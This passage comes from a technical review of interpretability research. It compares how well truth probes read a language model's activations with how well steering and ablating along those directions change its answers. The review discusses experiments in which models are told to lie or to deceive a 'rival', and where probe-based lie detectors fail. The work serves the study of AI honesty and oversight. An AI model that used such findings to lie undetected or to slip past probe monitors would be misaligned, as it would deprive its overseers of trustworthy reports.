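Sadeghi and Becker repeated both measurements at ten depths. The table gives the truthfulness results for five of those depths. The AUROC is for the best direction at each layer, and the effect is for the mean difference.

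| Depth | LLaMA, AUROC | LLaMA, effect | Qwen, AUROC | Qwen, effect | Gemma, AUROC | Gemma, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.874 | 0.063 | 0.821 | 0.014 |
| 31% | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.932 | 0.269 | 0.927 | 0.246 |
| 44% | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.961 | 0.600 | 0.968 | 0.561 |
| 63% | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.961 | 0.121 | 0.959 | 0.047 |
| 88% | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.945 | 0.136 | 0.949 | 0.033 |

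From the middle layers on, a probe reads truth almost equally well at every layer, but the effect of steering falls by three quarters or more. Each layer had its own limit on side effects, so the steering effects are not strictly comparable between layers. In LLaMA, however, the limit was higher at layer 28 than at layer 14 (0.0062 compared with 0.0013), so a smaller push can't explain why steering failed at layer 28. The late signal may be a leftover that the model no longer uses, like x1 in the toy model. Or the model may still use it at a different position, since the probes read the end of a finished answer while steering acts from the end of the prompt.

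Steering worked best 31 to 44 percent of the way through the model's layers. Yu and colleagues' directions became effective only when fitted at 60 to 75 percent, but steering does not have to be applied at that depth.

The layer with the highest AUROC was still a reasonable choice for steering. It gave 73 percent of the largest effect in LLaMA, 94 percent in Qwen and 68 percent in Gemma. But the AUROC curve is so flat that a small error in AUROC can lead to choosing a much worse layer. In Gemma, AUROC drops only from 0.971 at layer 24 to 0.964 at layer 27, while the steering effect drops from 0.381 to 0.046.

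The measure d′ may work better than AUROC because it does not level off near 1. An AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to a d′ of 2.9 and an AUROC of 0.998 to 4.1, so layers with almost equal AUROC can have clearly different d′. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranked layers by d′ for several behaviours in three models. Steering at the top-ranked layer recovered a median of 83 percent of the improvement possible at the best layer. Trying the top three recovered 97 percent, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. The method did worst on hallucination in all three models. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses AUROC to choose the layer for detection but chooses the steering layers separately.

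### Emotion in models that process text, sound and images

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, where they call choosing a steering layer by probe accuracy "a mistaken heuristic". They trained probes to recognise five emotions in text, speech and images. To steer, they added a mean-difference direction for an emotion, after removing the two main directions of variation in the dataset. A separate classifier then scored the emotion of the text the model wrote. The table gives the best layer for each purpose, with its depth in brackets.

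| Model | Layers | Best for reading | Best for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

Across three models, the best layer for reading ranges from 0.29 to 1.00 of the depth, and the best layer for steering only from 0.48 to 0.74. Wang and colleagues call this narrower band an architectural invariant, but the evidence is weak because three layers picked at random would fall within a band this narrow about one time in six. It is also doubtful that MiniCPM belongs in the band, because steering it towards joy at four layers had an effect of 0.02, with a confidence interval that included zero.

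The distance between the peaks also exaggerates the disagreement between reading and steering. Wang and colleagues had set two thresholds in advance as evidence of a dissociation, a correlation below 0.30 between the two curves and a gap of at least five layers between their peaks. All three models met the second threshold but none met the first, and the curves correlate positively in every model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, probe accuracy had already reached 95 percent of its maximum at layer 20, the best layer for steering. Probe accuracy was therefore high at that layer, but it did not distinguish the layer from later ones where steering no longer works, as with truth in the previous table.

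The most striking figure in the paper is a 26-fold difference in steering effect on Qwen2.5-Omni. It compares a push at four layers with a push at one:

| Where the push acts | Rise in the probability of joy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 |
| Layer 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 |
| Layer 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 |

Moving a single push from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.13 to its effect, and pushing at three extra layers adds another 0.40. Wang and colleagues argue that the position of the push matters more than the number of layers, because the move makes a single push seven times as effective. That ratio is a poor guide because the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero, and dividing by it can give almost any number.

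A larger experiment supports the more modest conclusion. Wang and colleagues steered at each of the model's 28 layers separately, generating 100 texts for each combination of layer, emotion and strength. At the higher strength, the effect on joy peaked at 0.194 in layer 18, and effects were near zero in layers 25 to 27. Layer 27 is the last, so no later layer can process a change made there.

They explain the peak with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final conversion into token scores to the activations of an earlier layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the word for the target emotion usually enters the top 50 candidates only at layer 23. A push would therefore have to come before the model has settled on its words, but after the emotion has become readable. Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a formula:

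effect ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − c).

They fitted θ and c separately for each model. The formula's predicted peak matches the measured one at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-Omni, is one layer too late in Phi-4, and is nine layers off in MiniCPM. Because each model has two adjustable constants and only one peak to match, the two successes are weak support for the formula, and the failure in MiniCPM suggests that the formula is missing something.

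### Predicting steering from the logit lens

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens to choose the steering layer. The tasks have one-word answers, such as the day after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". At each layer, Billa counted how often the logit lens ranked the correct word first. Billa then added a mean-difference vector that favoured one answer and measured how much that answer's probability rose.

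In five models, each tested on 23 or 24 pairs of concepts such as Europe and Asia, a pair's highest logit-lens accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. Within a single task, the correlation between accuracy and steering effect across layers was 0.63 to 0.92.

Trained probes were much less informative about where to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, their accuracy was above 93 percent at all 26 layers, which gave little reason to prefer one layer over another. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the probe's best layer raised the probability of the target by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The gap was smaller for geography (0.034 compared with 0.084) and arithmetic (0.113 compared with 0.130). The layer chosen by the logit lens was at or very near the best one for steering in all five tasks, but only if the last layer was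 excluded. When the last layer was included, the logit lens chose it for geography, and steering there achieved 0.1 percent of the possible effect.

The correlations also overstate how well the logit lens predicts steering effects. Logit-lens accuracy and steering effects both rise towards the end of the model, and controlling for depth reduces the overall correlation across layers from 0.78 to 0.51. Many of the concept pairs have almost no logit-lens accuracy and almost no steering effect, which raises the correlation between pairs. Among pairs with an accuracy above 10 percent, that correlation is 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B, although it stays at 0.84 or more in the other three models. The logit lens clearly fails to predict steering for odd and even numbers. Its accuracy on them reaches 27 percent, but steering raises the probability of the target word by less than 0.01,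 because the direction does not point towards that word.

Billa's explanation is that the conversion into token scores is roughly linear, so adding a vector changes the scores by what that vector would produce by itself. The logit lens therefore finds layers where an added vector acts almost directly on the output word. An intervention on truth can act less directly. The heads that Campbell and colleagues patched to make LLaMA-2-70b-chat answer honestly add almost nothing directly to the answer's logits, so a search for layers where the answer word is already visible would probably have missed them.

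The best depth for steering may therefore depend on what the experimenter measures. Billa measured the next word and found that steering Gemma-2-2B worked best at layers 22 to 24 of 26 and had almost no effect at the middle layer. Sadeghi and Becker also measured sentiment by the next word, and in LLaMA and Qwen the effect was largest at the deepest layer they tested, 88 percent of the way through. For truthfulness, which they measured by the likelihood of whole answers, the effect was largest much earlier.

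### Pushes that fade

*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) extends the comparison to speech recognition systems, which make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. Probes can read a speaker's sex, age group and accent from these systems' activations. Bourrel and colleagues tried to improve the transcripts by pushing the activations of a group with more errors towards those of a group with fewer.

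Probe accuracy was only sometimes a useful guide to which layer to steer. For sex in the Whisper model, probe accuracy and the benefit of steering had a rank correlation of 0.004 across layers, and the best layer was 9 for reading and 23 for steering. For age in the HuBERT model, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layer was 13 for reading and 12 for steering. The low Whisper correlation is weak evidence of a real mismatch, because steering produced very little benefit to predict. In 22 follow-up tests of selected settings, steering never lowered the steered group's error rate by more than 0.7 percentage points.

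Steering can change a probe's classifications at the next layer but have little effect on the model's output. In Wav2Vec2, Bourrel and colleagues steered recordings of male speakers towards "female" at layer 4. At the next layer, the share that a probe classified as female rose from 8 to 99.9 percent, but by the last layer it was 40.6 percent with steering and 39.7 percent without. The word error rate rose slightly, from 36.8 to 36.9 percent. In Whisper, a similar shift lasted to the last layer, where the share in the target class was 97 percent instead of 5, but the error rate fell by only 0.24 points.

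Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, observed a steering effect fade in a language model. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and, after every sentence, rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Adding a probe's weight vector at one layer did not change the ratings. Probes at later layers detected an effect at first, but it disappeared within a few layers. When the researchers added probe vectors at layers 7 to 14 together, the effect lasted through to the output.

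The mean difference worked at a single layer and had less effect on emotions the researchers were not trying to change. But its largest effect on the intended emotion was smaller than that of the probe vectors, so here too it was not better on every measure.

Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to later layers that correct the intervention, which would require those layers to write the opposite vector into the residual stream. But the probes at later layers have their own weight vectors. If these point in other directions, the probe readings could return to normal while the added vector is still there. One could test this by projecting the later activations onto the original direction, with and without the intervention. The gap between the two runs would shrink if later layers cancelled the vector and persist otherwise.

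## Removing what a truth probe reads

To test whether a model needs the information a probe reads, an experimenter has to remove that information, whereas steering adds a direction. In two experiments from 2026, removing a truth probe's direction flipped 18 percent of one model's answers and corrected none of another's. Both figures are hard to interpret because removing one direction may leave most of the information in place.

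### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They studied BERT, an early Google language model trained to fill in missing words. They removed six linguistic properties, one at a time, from its final activations and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

A single probe rarely uses all the information about a property, so they removed each one in rounds:

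1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the classifier's directions out of the activations.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until it does no more than one point better than always guessing the commonest label.

This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Any large change to the activations could harm BERT's predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a comparison. All values in the table are percentages except the number of directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 percent of the words correctly, because in this version of the test it could see the word it had to predict.

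| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
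| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can identify where phrases start with 85 percent accuracy, but BERT predicts words slightly better when that information is removed. Probes for the 45 parts of speech are only a little more accurate, yet removing part-of-speech information makes BERT's predictions far worse. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing the property harms prediction is close to zero (p = 0.87).

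Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The damage also increases with each increase in the number of directions removed, which ranges from 22 to 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing 738 random directions does nearly as much damage as removing the grammatical relations, so that result is weak evidence that BERT uses them. The evidence is better for parts of speech, where removing the property does 28 to 44 points more damage than removing random directions.

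Elazar and colleagues also checked whether each removal had erased only the intended property. They gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the step that predicts the word. This restored prediction accuracy for most properties, but only to 74 percent for grammatical relations. Removing grammatical relations had therefore destroyed other information too.

Removing a property did not always do the most harm at the layer where a probe reads it most easily. A probe can read the 12 parts of speech with more than 80 percent accuracy at every layer of BERT, but removing them hurt performance most at layer 11 of 12, by about 41 points. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read the parts of speech accurately only in the later layers.

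A property removed from an early layer may also return in later ones. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the word left unmasked, new probes at later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate. The later layers had recovered most of the property, either from information that no linear probe could read or from clues in the activations of other words in the sentence.

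### Why removing one direction is not enough

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) says a removal should be complete, leaving nothing of the targeted property, and selective, leaving other properties unchanged. The paper measures both with separately trained "validation" probes, because nobody can directly inspect what a model represents.

INLP can leave some of a property in place while removing more than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a more exact way to erase a property, repeated the BERT experiment and found that probes still did better than always guessing the most common label after 20 rounds of INLP, even though INLP removes hundreds of dimensions. With the more exact method, the effect of removing part-of-speech information was again concentrated in layer 11, while probes do best at earlier layers.

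Truth experiments usually remove much less, often only one direction. In the first toy model, the state after layer 3 is (t, t). If a probe reads only x1, removing its direction leaves (0, t), and a new probe can read the truth value perfectly from x2. The model's answer also stays the same, but only because the model uses the copy in x2.

How much a removal leaves behind depends on the angle between the removed direction and the mean difference. If δ is the mean difference and r is the removed direction, scaled to length 1, the difference that remains is

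δ′ = δ − (δ · r) r,

which has length |δ| sin φ, where φ is the angle between r and δ. Removing the mean-difference direction itself makes the averages for true and false statements equal. But the near-optimal probes that Sadeghi and Becker tested had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. Removing one of those would leave 89 to 97 percent of the average difference in place.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this by training a new probe after each removal. The models were small networks that had to track something in a sequence, such as the number of open brackets. Jiang removed one probe direction in 15 combinations of model and task, with four training runs for each. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

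The effect on the model's own accuracy was therefore misleading both ways. On the bracket task, removing one direction lowered a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe could still recover the number of open brackets perfectly. The drop shows that the model is sensitive to that direction, but not what would happen if the information were gone.

The opposite happened when a pretrained Mamba model (an alternative to the transformer) had to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Removing one direction lowered accuracy by 0.02 percent, but removing the whole subspace that INLP found eliminated nearly all of it. Jiang attributes part of this difference to the probe's weights, which were learned from rescaled activations. Converting them back to the original scale gave a direction along which the activations hardly varied, so removing that direction barely changed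 them.

None of these tasks involves truth, and INLP cannot remove information that is present only in a nonlinear form. But training one more probe after the removal takes little effort, and without it researchers can't tell whether the removal failed or the model doesn't need the information.

### Which features of a truth probe matter

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe into parts and removed each one separately. They prompted Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly and asked it whether simple statements were true or false. The probe was Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction t_G, which was fitted at the last token of the prompt in layer 20 of 42 and separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

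To get the parts, they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that other researchers had already trained on this layer. It approximates an activation h as a sum of learned feature directions:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄.

Each d_i is the direction of one feature, and f_i is how strongly that feature is active. Most f_i are zero for any given text. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways:

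- **By alignment with the probe.** If w is the probe's weight vector, the score is |w · d_i|. It is large when activating the feature would strongly change the probe's output.
- **By gradient.** Let M be the logit of True minus the logit of False. The score is the average size of ∂M/∂f_i, which estimates how much a small change in the feature would move the model's answer.

The two rankings have little in common. Their top 100 lists share 12 features, and the overlap stays between 11 and 14 percent for lists of 16 to 200 features. Chance would give fewer than one shared feature in the top 100, but the rank correlation over all features is only 0.10.

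Tiwari and colleagues then removed features by subtracting f_i d_i from the activation. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing the same number of features flipped 6 percent when they ranked highly only for alignment with the probe, and 1 percent when they were chosen at random. The model still answered True or False every time, so the flips don't come from a general breakdown.

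The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when they ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then flipped 12.2 percent of answers, and probe-only features flipped 8.5 percent.

### The probe's direction still affects the answer

Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the model does use what the probe reads, although the paper's title suggests that it doesn't. The table gives the effect of removing the probe's whole direction and of removing different sets of 16 features. The last column is the relative change in the probe's output.

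| What was removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole direction t_G | 18.1% | not given |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

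The direction affects the answers, and 16 features account for nearly all of its effect. Tiwari and colleagues found these features by training a mask to select the ones needed to reproduce the probe's output. This method takes into account how active each feature is, which alignment doesn't measure. A feature with an alignment of 0.2 and an activation of 20 adds 4 to the probe's output, while one with an alignment of 0.6 adds nothing when it is inactive.

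Removing the 16 best-aligned features took away 13.9 percent of the activation's length, compared with 5.7 percent for the shared features, so some of the best-aligned features must be quite active, and inactivity can't be the whole explanation. These features may be about equally active for true and false statements, and so would shift the probe's output by about the same amount for both without helping to separate them.

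Choosing features by gradient alone worked no better than choosing them by alignment, even though the gradient was computed from the model's answer. Like attribution patching, the gradient estimates the effect of a small change, so it can be wrong about the effect of removing a feature completely. The experiment is therefore evidence against both ways of choosing features, but not against the probe.

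It may be unclear which features a logistic regression probe reads. Tiwari and colleagues trained such probes with different penalties on large weights. All were at least 98 percent accurate on the training data, but the probe with the strongest penalty shared only about four of its top 30 features with the unpenalised one. The researchers therefore left logistic regression out of their main experiment.

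Even when Tiwari and colleagues removed the whole direction, only 18.1 percent of answers flipped, whereas Yu and colleagues flipped every answer in the same model. But Yu and colleagues removed their direction at every layer. Tiwari and colleagues removed theirs at only one, so later layers could still have recovered information about truth from earlier tokens.

### Flips towards False, not towards honesty

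Removing 16 shared features on 800 statements changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. Part of this imbalance arises because the model had originally answered True 710 times and False only 90 times. A smaller imbalance remains after accounting for this, since 12 percent of the True answers flipped, compared with 4 percent of the False answers.

Removing the features lowered the model's accuracy from 40 to 33 percent, which means that about 74 of the 90 flips replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The model had been told to answer incorrectly, so the removal made it follow that instruction slightly better instead of making it honest. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the features provide evidence for answering True, and that without them the model is more likely to answer False.

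The unmodified model was not lying consistently either. It answered True to 89 percent of the statements, whether or not they were true, while consistent lying would have brought its accuracy close to zero. The experiment therefore measures influence on the choice between two words, one of which the model strongly prefers, and shows little about how a model turns a truth value into a lie.

The SAE also misses part of the activation. Its reconstructions have an average cosine of 0.89 with the original activations, and their squared error is about a fifth of the activations' squared length. Subtracting features leaves the missing part in the residual stream, where it may still carry information about truth. Tiwari and colleagues tested only one model, layer and SAE, so we don't know how well the percentages hold for others.

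### No effect in Minerva-7B

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, report a more extreme result for Minerva-7B-Instruct, a 32-layer model trained mainly on Italian and English. They gave it 25 falsehoods in five framings, all in Italian. The model usually corrected a falsehood that the prompt stated openly. But it accepted 18 of the 25 when the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?"

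The model accepted a falsehood in 29 of the 125 prompts. Davide and Collovà then looked for the true answer in the activations of layers 19 to 29 using a Jacobian lens, which resembles the logit lens but also estimates how later layers would transform the activation. In 25 of the 29 prompts, the true word, such as "Paris", was among the ten highest-scoring words somewhere in those layers. They call these 25 prompts suppressed.

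They next removed the direction for the false word, here "London", at every token position in layers 19 to 29. Two people who did not know which intervention had produced each answer judged that 11 of the 25 answers were corrected and 3 were made worse. Removing a random direction, the direction for an unrelated word, or the direction for the true word corrected none.

For comparison, Davide and Collovà trained a linear probe to tell true premises from false ones, using 640 prompts about 64 other facts. The probe was most accurate at layer 10, 32 percent of the way through the model, where it was right 77 percent of the time. Removing its direction in layers 19 to 29 corrected none of the 25 answers and changed only three outputs. They conclude that a model can represent truth in a form that a probe can read but that doesn't control the model's output.

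The choice of layers makes this conclusion doubtful. Probe accuracy in layers 19 to 29 is only about 61 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The paper doesn't specify whether the removed direction came from the probe at layer 10 or from probes in the later layers. If it came from layer 10, it may no longer have matched the truth direction nine or more layers later, since truth directions can rotate between layers. If it came from the later layers, it came from a weak probe. In both cases, the experiment left layer 10 unchanged, so it did not test the layer where the probe is most accurate.

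The removal was probably also incomplete. The probe used logistic regression, whose direction can differ a lot from the mean difference. Davide and Collovà also did not train a new probe afterwards to check what was left.

Even a complete removal might not have corrected any answers. The probe reads whether the premise is false. If Minerva uses this information, it is presumably to reject false premises, so removing it should make the model accept more falsehoods. The 25 suppressed prompts can't show this effect because the model had already accepted the falsehood in all of them.

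A better test would remove the probe's direction on the 96 prompts where Minerva stated the truth despite a false premise. Davide and Collovà didn't try this, but they used these prompts, along with 20 that had true premises, to check their method for removing words. Removing the true word's direction made the true answer disappear from 99 of the 116 replies, compared with 3 for a random direction. If removing the probe's direction made Minerva accept the false premises, that would suggest the information the probe reads does affect the model's answers.

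The removal that succeeded acts much more directly on the output. When Davide and Collovà removed the direction for a true name, Minerva produced sentences such as "The Mona Lisa was painted by an Italian artist named Italian painter". The method mostly stops the model from producing a particular word, and the 11 corrections may show only that the true name is often the next candidate once the false one is blocked. Blocking "London" is different from removing a signal that the premise is false, so the contrast between 11 and 0 doesn't show that the model makes no use of that signal.

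### Interventions in 48 combinations of model and dataset

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), a larger study, found effects for most of the truth directions it tested. It used 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of statements (on city locations, uses of medicines and word meanings), giving 48 combinations. The study added directions instead of removing them, so its results show whether the models respond to a direction but not whether they depend on it.

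They cut each statement off before its last word or words, as in "The city of Riga is located in", and added or subtracted a truth direction at the last remaining token. They then measured how the log probability of the correct ending changed, and did the same for a random ending of equal length. The effect of interest is

β₃ = (change in correct ending when adding − change when subtracting) − (the same difference for the random ending).

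Suppose, with made-up figures, that adding the direction raises the log probability of the correct ending by 0.5 and subtracting the direction lowers it by 0.7, while the log probability of the random ending rises by 0.1 and falls by 0.1, respectively. Then β₃ is (0.5 + 0.7) − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.0. Any damage an intervention does to the model equally in both directions cancels out.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared four directions: the mean difference, one from the method of Bürger and colleagues, one from a support vector machine (SVM), and one from their own method, sAwMIL. An SVM is a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both classes. sAwMIL trains an SVM on all the tokens of a statement and learns which of them carry the truth signal. Both SVMs learned to separate true statements from everything else, including statements about invented places and medicines.

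The table shows the number of combinations, out of 48, in which β₃ differed significantly from zero, and the average effect size, in standard deviations of the unexplained variation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call this size the normalized interaction effect, which is different from the normalized indirect effect measured in LLaMA-2. Each push is 1 or 3 standard deviations of the probe's scores.

| Direction | Significant, strength 1 | Significant, strength 3 | Size, strength 1 | Size, strength 3 |
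|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL | 33 | 41 | 0.350 | 0.439 |
| Bürger and colleagues' method | 32 | 40 | 0.329 | 0.411 |
| SVM | 28 | 34 | 0.253 | 0.334 |
| Mean difference | 7 | 24 | 0.068 | 0.155 |

With the best directions, the intervention had a significant effect in more than four fifths of the combinations, so directions found by probes commonly influence the output. But more accurate probes didn't always find directions with larger effects. The SVM classified statements better than Bürger and colleagues' method, but its direction had a smaller effect.

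The count of significant results may overstate how well all four methods work. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad counted effects of either sign, so a "true" direction that made the correct ending less likely would also count as a success. The random ending is also an easy comparison because it may not be a plausible answer. A direction that represents how likely text is, rather than whether it is true, could still raise the probability of "Latvia" relative to a random word. Comparing "Latvia" with another country would be a stricter test.

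### Why the mean difference comes last

The weak result for the mean difference conflicts with Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness and with Marks and Tegmark's experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, where the mean difference changed verdicts far more than logistic regression did. Based on the methods used to produce the table, differences in design seem to explain at least part of the conflict.

The mean difference did surprisingly worse than Bürger and colleagues' method. All three datasets contain almost equal numbers of true and false statements, both with and without "not". This balance cancels out the polarity-dependent parts, so the mean difference points the same way as t_G. If Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad computed t_G as Bürger and colleagues did, the two directions should have been nearly parallel at any given layer. The gap between 24 and 40 significant results would then have to come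 mostly from the strength of the push or the choice of layers.

However, the pseudocode in *The Trilemma of Truth* computes this direction by predicting the truth labels from the activations, whereas Bürger and colleagues predict the activations from the labels. The pseudocode therefore gives a direction like the Fisher discriminant, which Sadeghi and Becker found good for reading truth but usually worse for steering truthfulness. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, its results do conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's.

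The strength of the push may explain some of the gap in either case. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad scaled the push by the spread of each probe's scores. For the mean difference, δ, they computed the scores with Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance within each class, but added δ itself. A push of "3 standard deviations" may therefore have been effectively weaker for the mean difference than for the other directions.

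The figures fit this explanation. Tripling the strength of the push made the effect of the mean difference 2.3 times as large, but increased the effects of the other directions by only 25 to 32 percent. The other directions seem to have been close to their maximum effect, while the mean difference was still far from its own. Stronger pushes would show whether its effect eventually matches theirs.

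The two experiments also intervene at different moments. Marks and Tegmark changed the activations at the end of a complete statement and measured the verdict that followed. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad intervened after an incomplete one, such as "The city of Riga is located in", though they themselves argue that this part of a sentence can't carry a truth signal. Even a direction that is good at changing a stored truth value may have none to change there. Their experiment comes closer to measuring whether a direction helps the model choose the correct word.

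The two studies also chose layers differently. Marks and Tegmark steered at two token positions in seven layers chosen by patching, whereas Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered at one position in one layer at a time. For each probe, they tested the five layers where it classified best and kept the one with the median β₃. Truth often remains readable in late layers where steering no longer works, so selecting layers by classification performance could have put some probes at a disadvantage. Because each probe had its own five layers, the four directions may also have been tested at different depths.

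None of the 16 models is a LLaMA-2 model, and in LLaMA-2 the mean difference had a much smaller advantage over logistic regression at 70 billion parameters than at 13 billion. An experiment could separate the effect of the model from that of the design by adding the same four directions to LLaMA-2-13B, at the same layers and with equal side effects on unrelated text, and measuring both its true/false verdicts and its choice of the last word.

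## Whether a lie detector needs a direction the model uses

A lie detector only has to predict when a model is lying, so an activation that plays no part in the answer may be good enough. In the first toy model, x1 stops affecting the output after layer 3 but still gives the truth value of every statement. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses about mechanisms, but says that a merely correlated activation may be acceptable if the correlation also holds on the data where the probe will be used. The disagreement is about how to make sure the correlation holds on that data.

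### Good detectors that don't steer

Keeping only the directions that steer a model would exclude some useful hallucination detectors. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that separates fake from real cases with an AUROC of 1.000, while the direction that steers the model scores only about 0.7 as a detector. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering along the directions of useful hallucination probes corrected none of the hallucinations.

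In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) trained probes for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust, and restricted them to the part of activation space where changes affect the output most. The restriction improved steering by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, but lowered detection accuracy by about 3 percent, so it was a slight disadvantage for detection alone.

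*Probing the Geometry of Truth* provides the best support for using a truth detector without causal evidence that the model uses the direction it reads. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked, without retraining, on statements joined by "and" or "or", trivia questions, exam questions, and questions about a supplied passage. On the exam questions, they generally did better than probes trained on exam questions, and including incorrect worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference to their scores.

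The paper also used a probe to filter answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered each trivia question 20 times, and 55.3 percent of its answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3 percent of the answers, and 64.1 percent of those were correct. It therefore removed about 35 percent of the wrong answers and 7 percent of the right ones.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* includes no interventions and says it is unclear whether its probes have a causal role. That hardly matters if the probes are used only to filter out wrong answers and do it well. But wrong trivia answers are usually mistakes, and a lie detector has to work when the model has the right answer and gives a different one.

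### Features that survive a change of prompt

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* provides the best evidence that causal features make better detectors. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly, starting from an account of how it solves each task. For example, to judge whether a price is within a range, the model has to compare the price with both limits. They located such intermediate results by searching for subspaces where swapping activations between two runs changes the answer as the account predicts.

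The table compares the AUROC of probes at these causal locations with that of probes at the last token of the prompt. All the probes were trained on the familiar prompts.

| Task | Prompts | Last token | Causal location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | familiar | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Price range | different currency | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| Price range | typing errors | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| Recalling facts | familiar | 0.895 | 0.895 |
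| Recalling facts | different language | 0.808 | 0.910 |
| Recalling facts | different worked examples | 0.858 | 0.917 |

The two probes performed about equally well on familiar prompts, but the causal one did better after every change, although its lead on prompts with typing errors was barely larger than noise. Huang and colleagues also tested a method that copies the intermediate result from a new prompt into runs on familiar ones and checks whether the output changes as predicted. It was the best predictor on 8 of 10 altered tasks.

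Basing a lie detector on representations the model uses requires knowing how the model solves the task, and nobody yet knows this for lying in as much detail as for some other tasks. Even a representation that strongly influences the answer may predict its correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues found such representations in early layers, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

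### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

A detector trained only on honest behaviour, like the probe in the LLaMA-2 lying experiment, could be reading either the truth or the coming answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game that separates the two. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the prompt also assigns a letter to each value, and the letters change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by reading which letter comes next.

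| User | Secret bit (truth) | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are identical, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" trained only on those trials are the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

On rival trials the two labels are always opposite, and exchanging the labels inverts the AUROC:

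AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth.

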